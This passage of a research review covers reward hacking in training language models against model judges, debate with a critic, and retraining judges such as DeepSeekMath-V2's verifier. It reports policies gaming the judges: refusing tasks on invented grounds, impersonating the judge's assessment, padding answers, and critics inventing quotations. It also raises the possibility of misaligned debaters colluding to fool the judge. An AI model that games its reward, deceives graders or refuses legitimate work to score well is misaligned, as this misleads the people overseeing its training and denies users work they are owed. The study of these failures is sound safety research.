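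All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the experiment did not properly test the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. The exception had 0.6 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion, but it solved about as many problems, so even it was not clearly weaker. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but no sooner than it fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a slightly lower AUC.

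A judge's accuracy also depends partly on which model's answers it grades. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, for example, scored 0.70 on the larger policy's answers and 0.76 on the smaller one's. Song and colleagues likewise found that a more capable policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. So even if the second account is right, a judge could become less accurate if the policy it grades improves a great deal.

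AUC also doesn't capture everything about a judge. The Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and the Qwen judge with 3 billion had almost the same AUC, but their fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.82. Wang screened eight other measurements that developers could make before training, and found one whose rank correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95 over the first eight pairs. When he tested it on three new judges, it put two of them in the wrong order. AUC ranked all three correctly, though a random ranking would do so one time in six.

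### Larger models

Experiments with larger models also suggest that the judge matters more than the size of the policy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. The judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria, while the stronger one, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92%.

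Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel members rejected. Over the medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. They repeated the training with the weaker judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion. The share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A policy more than four times as large therefore exploited the judge to about the same extent, which is what the second account predicts.

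The stronger judge still made mistakes that the policy could exploit. They were of the same kinds as the weaker judge's and in similar proportions, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many. For example, both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. A better judge of the same type may therefore slow reward hacking and limit the damage without removing the cause.

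The evidence for ordinary reward models is similar. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models lead to less overoptimisation and that the size of the policy matters little. The finding about policies comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared only two policy sizes and noted that other internal results contradicted it.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* provides some support for the first account. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that picked the better of two stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, rated the policies' stories. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before choosing, the largest policy's rating peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The next largest policy's rating peaked at about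 step 320, and the two smallest policies' ratings peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. The more capable policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner.

The largest policy reached the highest peak rating, and when the judge answered without reasoning, larger policies got higher ratings. Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. Among judges that did not reason, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of a 4-billion-parameter policy's five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630. Among judges that reasoned, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

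Developers can also limit hacking by changing the training method. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with a weaker judge and a penalty on large gradients produced the same result as training with a stronger judge and no penalty.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the more accurate judge can be easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a small model with a version of it trained further to grade mathematics. Before the experiment, the trained version was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. Yet on hard problems, policies learned to exploit the trained version in all three runs and the original in only one. The further training had improved the model's grading in general but made it much worse at rejecting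 certain worthless answers. It accepted one kind of worthless answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

A flaw like this barely affects a judge's accuracy if the test set contains few such answers, but a policy that learns to exploit the flaw will produce many more of them. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the combination of policy and judge. On this third view, neither the judge's lead nor its average skill is enough to predict whether hacking will begin.

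Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They saved versions of one reasoning judge as it learned to predict the 32-billion-parameter judge's choices. A version that predicted those choices correctly 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that did so 82.3% of the time. Reasoning judges were always more accurate than non-reasoning judges of the same size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the non-reasoning judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating. Raychev and colleagues trained the two types of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

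### Judges that write out their reasoning

Liu and colleagues compared the same two types of judge and got the opposite result. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score, and were then trained to match its scores. Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies' answers to new prompts.

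All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking them. The training judge's scores climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest judge. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

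When the training judge was a reasoning model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the scores given by gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with the training judge's. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did little to predict this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, below the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge's 87.8.

But the scores were misleading. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, and by the end the Llama policy was getting them by refusing the tasks on invented grounds. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about this, but it still didn't detect the problem.

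The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, used similar methods and scored 86.2% on a benchmark of difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 as the grader, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. The two Qwen policies scored lower, so the outcome depends partly on the policy.

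The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had been trained to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges only to match its scores, policies hacked them in the usual way. Policies also got higher ratings from gpt-oss-120b when the judges used to train them wrote about 980 tokens before each score rather than about 40.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge learns more from detailed examples of reasoning than from scores alone. Their experiments do not rule out the less encouraging explanation that a judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b closely may also acquire its blind spots, so that an answer which fools the judge fools gpt-oss-120b as well. Developers would then mistake the policy's hacking for success, whereas if the judge imitated gpt-oss-120b less exactly, gpt-oss-120b could catch the policy's tricks and reveal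 the hacking.

### When two judges agree

Shared preferences might also explain why the two studies of reasoning judges disagree. In each study, the judges that did better were of the same type as the final judge that rated the results. Liu and colleagues used a final judge that wrote out its reasoning and found that reasoning judges did better, while Raychev and colleagues used one that gave only a verdict and found that non-reasoning judges did better. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results but did not test it. When they had another model, with 235 billion parameters, compare some of the stories, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

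An independent judge can catch some of the mistakes that a training judge misses. Wang gave the wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. At most 5% of the answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge also fooled the Llama judge, compared with 7% to 36% of those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges. Some of the answers in the latter group, however, were correct, and the checking program had misread them. A stronger training judge may therefore let fewer errors through, but the remaining errors may be more likely to fool other judges. Zhou found that errors carried over more strongly, even to models from other developers.

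Strong judges can also agree because they have the same incomplete instructions. After the medical training with gpt-oss-120b as judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so even a judge that applied it perfectly would reward padding.

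The more often a second judge rejects wrong answers that fooled the training judge, the stronger the evidence its approval provides. Suppose only 20% of the answers the training judge accepts are right, and the second judge accepts 90% of those right answers but also 75% of the wrong ones. Its approval then raises the chance that an answer is right from 20% to only 23%. If it accepted 10% of the wrong ones instead, the chance would rise to 69%. To find out which case they are in, developers need some answers they can check without either judge.

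## Using a critic to help a judge weaker than the policy

A lab training the best model in existence has no stronger model to use as a judge. It can use an older model, which the new one will soon overtake, or the new model itself. Debate is a way to get more accurate verdicts from such a judge. Before deciding, the judge reads an argument against the answer, written by a model as capable as the one that wrote the answer.

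Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, two models each gave an answer and argued for it, and a person judged the debate. Most recent experiments use a simpler form, with one answer and a critic.

### How the game produces a reward

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a single policy to be both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. A frozen judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. They sample the judge's verdict eight times. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

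Each role learns from comparisons. To train the solver, the policy writes several solutions to one problem, and each gets its own critique. To train the critic, the policy writes several critiques of the same solution. If the critic can expose an error in a solution, that solution scores lower than a sound one, even if the judge alone would have accepted both. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They don't require the critic to be fair or even honest, because its job is to make the reward more accurate.

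In the earlier example, the policy wrote that 17 × 4 is 58 and ended with 398. The critic only has to write that 17 × 4 is 68, and the judge can confirm this with one multiplication. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.2. If the critic finds the error in 60% of the wrong answers, and the judge rejects every answer in which it sees a real error, the FPR falls to 0.28 and J rises to 0.62.

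But the critic also objects to correct answers. If its false objections lead the judge to reject 30% of the correct answers it would otherwise have accepted, the TPR falls to 0.63 and J is only 0.35. With a judge that is more easily misled, the critic could make the reward worse than it would be without debate.

### Why a flaw may be easier to show than an answer is to find

The central claim of *AI safety via debate* is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A proof with 50 steps is valid only if every step holds, so a critic can refute it by showing that one step fails. The judge then only has to check that step, not the whole proof.

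There is a more precise version of this argument in complexity theory, which Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, set out before raising doubts about it. Unlike factoring, some problems have answers that are hard to check even when they are correct, and debate can help with these too. For example, to confirm that White can force a win from some position in a board game, a judge working alone would have to follow every possible reply by Black. In a debate, one side names a move for White, the other names Black's best reply, and so on, and the judge looks only at the final position. A claim is true if its defender can always win:

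∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … judge(question, answer, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = accept

This means that there is an argument c₁ such that, for every reply c₂, there is an argument c₃, and so on until the judge accepts. If longer problems get more rounds, a judge that can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that this class contains many problems that the judge could not solve alone.

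The result assumes perfect debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes this assumption with debates in which the side with the right answer needs only limited computation, whatever strategy its opponent uses. A dishonest debater may still be able to break a false claim into many parts, so that one of them is false but nobody can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

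*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried to train models on a protocol designed to prevent this problem, in which one model splits a claim into parts and a second estimates the probability that each part is true. Neither model clearly learned its role. But the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the parts often had little to do with the original claim, so this is weak evidence about debate between capable models.

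Lechner and colleagues object that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. In their theory, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. For any d above 1, there are problems that a learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels cause only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large. These are worst cases, so they don't predict how often debate will fail with real language models.

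### A judge that solves fewer problems than the policy

Before 2026, attempts to train debaters had modest results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), raised the judge's accuracy by 4% on reading-comprehension questions. They assigned each debater a side, so half had to defend a wrong answer. This setup can test whether debate helps the judge, but not whether it trains a policy to give better answers.

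Kenton and colleagues tested the policy's own answers. The policy was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, and kept half for testing. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

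| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with true answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) ≈ 0.45

This share is uncertain, partly because only one run used the true answers. If that run's real accuracy were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 0.759, the share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

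After accuracy peaked, it fell with the judge alone while the reward kept rising, but it stayed near the peak with a critic. This matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no true answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues also measured the judge's skill during training with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes/no judge and a policy that is wrong with probability p, this is the advantage gap from the theory of J, multiplied by a factor that depends only on p:

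MCC = (J / σ) × √(p(1 − p))

The MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone, and stayed stable for much longer with a critic. This fits the difference in accuracy.

Even without a critic, the policy briefly reached an accuracy about 6 percentage points above the judge's. With a critic, it reached about 8 points above and stayed there. This is better evidence that a policy can learn from a judge that is worse at solving the problems than the experiments with small models provided. But people had already solved all of these problems, so the result doesn't show that the policy passed human level.

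### What each side learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to include text that posed as the judge's assessment. Almost every solution contained such text 60% of the way through training. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge.

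In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured long arguments. Its critiques grew longer and longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

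The standard prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Its reward encouraged this, since it earned nothing for helping the judge accept a right answer. Some of its objections were about real gaps in the solutions, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

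In runs where a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training with the reward soon led it to ignore the prompt. It reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. This is a fairly mild test of whether debate can correct a misaligned model, because a prompt is easier to train away than a learned tendency.

Kenton and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out what was limiting the critic. The policy learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they used the true answers to reward it, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict. The policy could apparently recognise more errors than it could get the judge to recognise.

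The difficulty may be partly that the judge had to rule on the final answer. A solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer, so even a judge that accepts the critic's objection may have to solve the problem itself to decide whether the answer is right. Debate should have a larger advantage when the judge has to assess the reasoning, as with a proof.

### An even weaker judge, and a rebuttal

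Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The policy hacked this weaker judge faster, but adding a critic delayed the hacking. Letting the solver reply to the critique had made no difference with the normal judge, but here it helped further, bringing the policy's accuracy almost up to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a critic.

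The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the weakened judge. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Adding the reply therefore improved the training signal, even though neither side argued as its designers had hoped.

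Other changes did not help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it grade one solution at a time. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy, perhaps because the policy had to devote effort to the format. Preliminary debates that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone.

### When a critique improves the verdict

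Other researchers have tested critics without training on the verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree with a solution it rates as correct. Critiques helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

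Neither condition held in the other two pairs. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised the critique instead. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, these five pairs can't show which one matters more.

A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems. The table compares a judge that sees only the solution, as in ordinary training, with one that also sees a single critique. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. The same model writes both the solutions and the critiques.

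| Problems | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | With critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
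| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count five because they mainly compare debate with a judge that also reads the solver's defence of its own answer. On mathematics, reading that defence made the gpt-oss judge worse, so debate looks better in this comparison than in one with a judge that reads only the solution. Rebuttals after the first critique added little in all eight cases.

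Even where the critique helped, the judge may have been deferring to a better grader instead of weighing its argument. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Deference works well if the critic gives its honest assessment. It would fail badly if training rewarded the critic for objecting to everything, unless something checked the objections (meta-verification).

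People may make better use of a debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

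The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the people ended only slightly above that. They also had more room to improve than the models, because the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The study is therefore better evidence that debate can correct misconceptions than that people can supervise models more capable than themselves. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

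### Does the critic have to be trained?

Gould, Martin and others at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They imitated training by selecting from a large pool of samples. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker Qwen model, the judge, estimated the probability that each solution was right. They could then select more strongly for solutions that the judge rated as likely to be right, for critiques that lowered its estimate, or for both.

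On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding ordinary critiques prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

One of their examples shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict through a false claim. The solver had guessed a formula for the expected length of a random walk. After a critique that found no counterexample, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique cited a small case in which the formula gives 6, put the true value at 4, and brought the judge's probability down to zero. The formula does fail in that case, but the true value is 5.

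Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that a frozen critic did not help. A difference in method could explain this, since Arcadia Alignment selected among solutions the model already writes, while Kenton and colleagues trained the model. During training, a model can gradually learn a trick that defeats a fixed critic and use it on every question. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors are similar across questions, which would make such tricks easier to generalise than mathematical skill. Arcadia Alignment also averaged the judge's scores over many critiques of each solution, which is more reliable than using a single critique. But the frozen-critic runs were preliminary, so it is unclear whether the critic has to be trained.

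Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent training experiment in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, but the solver still became more accurate. This is possible under the theory of J. If the critic gets the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, J is still 0.2 and training still favours right answers.

That experiment used easier problems, which its policy could mostly solve from the start, and limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable policy, and put a word limit on the critiques. This limit probably explains part of the difference in results, since their critic also dominated the game without it. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how large that part is.

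The studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. A critique can improve a verdict if the critic has information the judge lacks and the judge can check it. Training can preserve that benefit if the critic can't win by style alone. Debate also depends on the two roles competing. Kenton and colleagues warn that if the policy were already misaligned, its two copies could cooperate to fool the judge.

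So far, the evidence that debate reduces hacking during training comes from problems with a short, known answer. An objection to an essay or a research plan may not come down to something as easy to check as 17 × 4. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress on such tasks with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. But in experiments by Liu and colleagues, a policy learned to fool that kind of judge.

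## Improving the judge as the policy improves

Debate gives a frozen judge more to read, but developers can also keep training the judge, which otherwise becomes less reliable as the policy changes. A judge learns to grade from a set of example answers, and a policy in training gradually stops writing answers like them. Its solutions may get longer, use other methods and contain subtler mistakes. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, as in Zhou's experiments with self-grading.

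### How much accuracy an old judge loses

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used older and newer models to imitate a policy that improves over time. The four weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and the five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each judge saw two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. An "old" judge had trained on the weaker models' answers and a "new" judge on the stronger models' answers. Two differences in accuracy measure how well the old judge lasts:

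change with age = old judge on new answers − old judge on old answers

gain from retraining = new judge on new answers − old judge on new answers

The old judge did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on the new answers across all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods. Retraining the judge helped in all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The results suggest that most of the old judge's loss came from its outdated training examples, not from the new answers being harder to grade. Adding the two differences compares the new judge on new answers with the old judge on old answers. For the three judges trained with direct preference optimization, the sum is between 1 and 3 points in the new judge's favour. Developers also don't need to start from scratch. When Singh and colleagues trained these three old judges further on new answers, the judges' losses shrank from 5.5, 1.6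 and 3.2 points to 2.9, 0.4 and 0.8.

The judges often lost more accuracy on new questions than on new answers. Nearly all of them were less accurate on questions missing from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. This is a bad sign for grading unsolved problems, since nobody can train a judge on correctly graded answers to them. The study probably also understates how fast a judge loses accuracy in reinforcement learning, because none of the models had trained against the judges.

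### Training on the policy's own answers

The obvious remedy is to train the judge on answers from the policy it will grade. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta, tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and gpt-oss-120b labelled each answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to reason about each answer and predict its label. The judge's accuracy on this policy's answers rose from 70.3% to 81.1%. They then froze the judge and used it to train the policy on 3,000 problems without reference answers.

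| Judge | Policy's average score on five competitions |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the policy's answers | 37.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% |

The best judge trained a better policy than gpt-oss-120b did, although gpt-oss-120b had supplied its labels. But it beat the ordinary Qwen3-32B by only 1.5 points on average and did worse on one of the five competitions.

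Whitehouse and colleagues also trained one judge on answers from a weaker Llama model and another on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Both judges became more accurate at grading the kind of answers they had trained on, but this did not produce a better policy. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* concludes that a judge's score on a fixed test may not predict how useful the judge is in training. Lyu and colleagues found the same mismatch, as did Raychev and colleagues.

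The small judge started with the same parameters as the policy, so it was learning to grade its own answers. Training barely raised its accuracy, from 56.6% to 56.9%. Fresh examples are not enough if the judge is too weak to learn from them. The method also needs a stronger model to write the labels, which the leading lab doesn't have. And since the judge learned only from answers the policy wrote before training, it could still become outdated as the policy changed during the run.

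*$V_1$* (2026) avoids this last problem by training one model to write and grade solutions at the same time, so it always practises grading on its current answers. Test cases supply the ground truth for both tasks. Joint training gives the model a new way to cheat. If it earns a reward for correctly rejecting pairs of wrong solutions, it may start to write empty solutions because they are easy to reject.

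### A judge trained on experts' scores

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method that retrains the judge repeatedly and eventually stops using human labels. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write and grade mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Its judge is reference-free, and researchers usually call such a judge a verifier and the policy a generator.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

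They then trained the judge with GRPO to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the judge's, the judge's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

so a judge that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof still gets half the reward. A further factor, R_format, is 1 if the judge follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

### Checking that the flaws exist

The judge can earn this reward in full even if it gives a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. In the earlier example, it could reject the solution to 17 × 24 by marking 17 × 20 = 340 as an error, although that step is correct, and miss the real mistake.

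To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored a set of the judge's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the judge's score for the proof. It rates the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1, and this rating, R_meta, becomes another factor in the judge's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

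Meta-verification raised the average quality of the judge's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The meta-verifier produced both figures, so they depend on its accuracy. The judge's scores for proofs were no more accurate than before. The analyses still matter because the policy uses them to revise its proofs and the later automatic labelling relies on them.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

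The policy starts as a copy of the trained judge, so it already has some skill at finding flaws. But Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate judge easily found errors. They therefore rewarded the policy for assessing itself accurately. It writes a proof Y, followed by an analysis Z in the judge's format, with its own score s′. The judge gives the proof a score s, and the reward is

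R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

where R_Y is the judge's score s.

When the judge scores a proof 0, the policy gets a reward of 0.24 if it described the fatal error and also scored the proof 0, and nothing if it called the proof complete. It gets the full reward of 1 when both it and the judge score the proof 1. The policy therefore does best by finding and repairing as many flaws as it can before it finishes, and by reporting the ones it can't repair.

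### Labels without human graders

Each round of training improves the judge first and then the policy. The judge for the next round starts from a model that combines both skills. As the policy improves, it writes proofs with flaws that the judge often misses in one reading, and the judge needs correct labels for these proofs to learn from them. Experts supplied the labels at first, with help from the judge's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

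1. The judge writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports flaws, the meta-verifier makes m assessments of whether they are real. The analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a valid flaw, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

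Suppose n is 64, k is 3, and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. Then the label for a proof with one fatal flaw depends on how often a single analysis identifies the flaw.

| Chance that one analysis notices the flaw | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 44.8% | 52.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Even if a judge misses a flaw in nine out of ten checks, repeating the check many times will almost always catch it. Training the judge on the labels from these repeated checks then teaches it to detect such flaws in a single check.

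The threshold k keeps valid proofs from being labelled as flawed. If 1% of analyses raise a false objection that the meta-verifier confirms, 47% of valid proofs will receive at least one such objection in 64 analyses. Requiring three such objections cuts the share of valid proofs labelled as flawed to under 3%. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

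### The results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could cost up to $3,000 per problem. Human experts graded only some of the results.

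| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024 | Human experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO 2025 | Human experts | Five of six problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Human experts | Four of six problems solved, partial credit on another |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Human experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, slightly behind on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house problems | The system's own judge | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
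| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | The system's own judge | Better proofs with more rounds of revision |

The best human score on Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates in North America, was 90. By the experts' marks, the system did better than the best human contestants, although it could try many more proofs than a student has time for. The experts were not the official contest graders, and solutions to the two 2024 contests had been public for about a year, so some may have been in the training data.

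Even so, the human grades are good evidence that training against a judge improved the policy's mathematics. The policy could not have scored 118 just by learning what its judge accepts, unless the experts had missed the same errors the judge missed. The comparison on the in-house problems is much weaker evidence, because the policy had trained to score well with this family of judges, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not.

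### What came from people and what from computation

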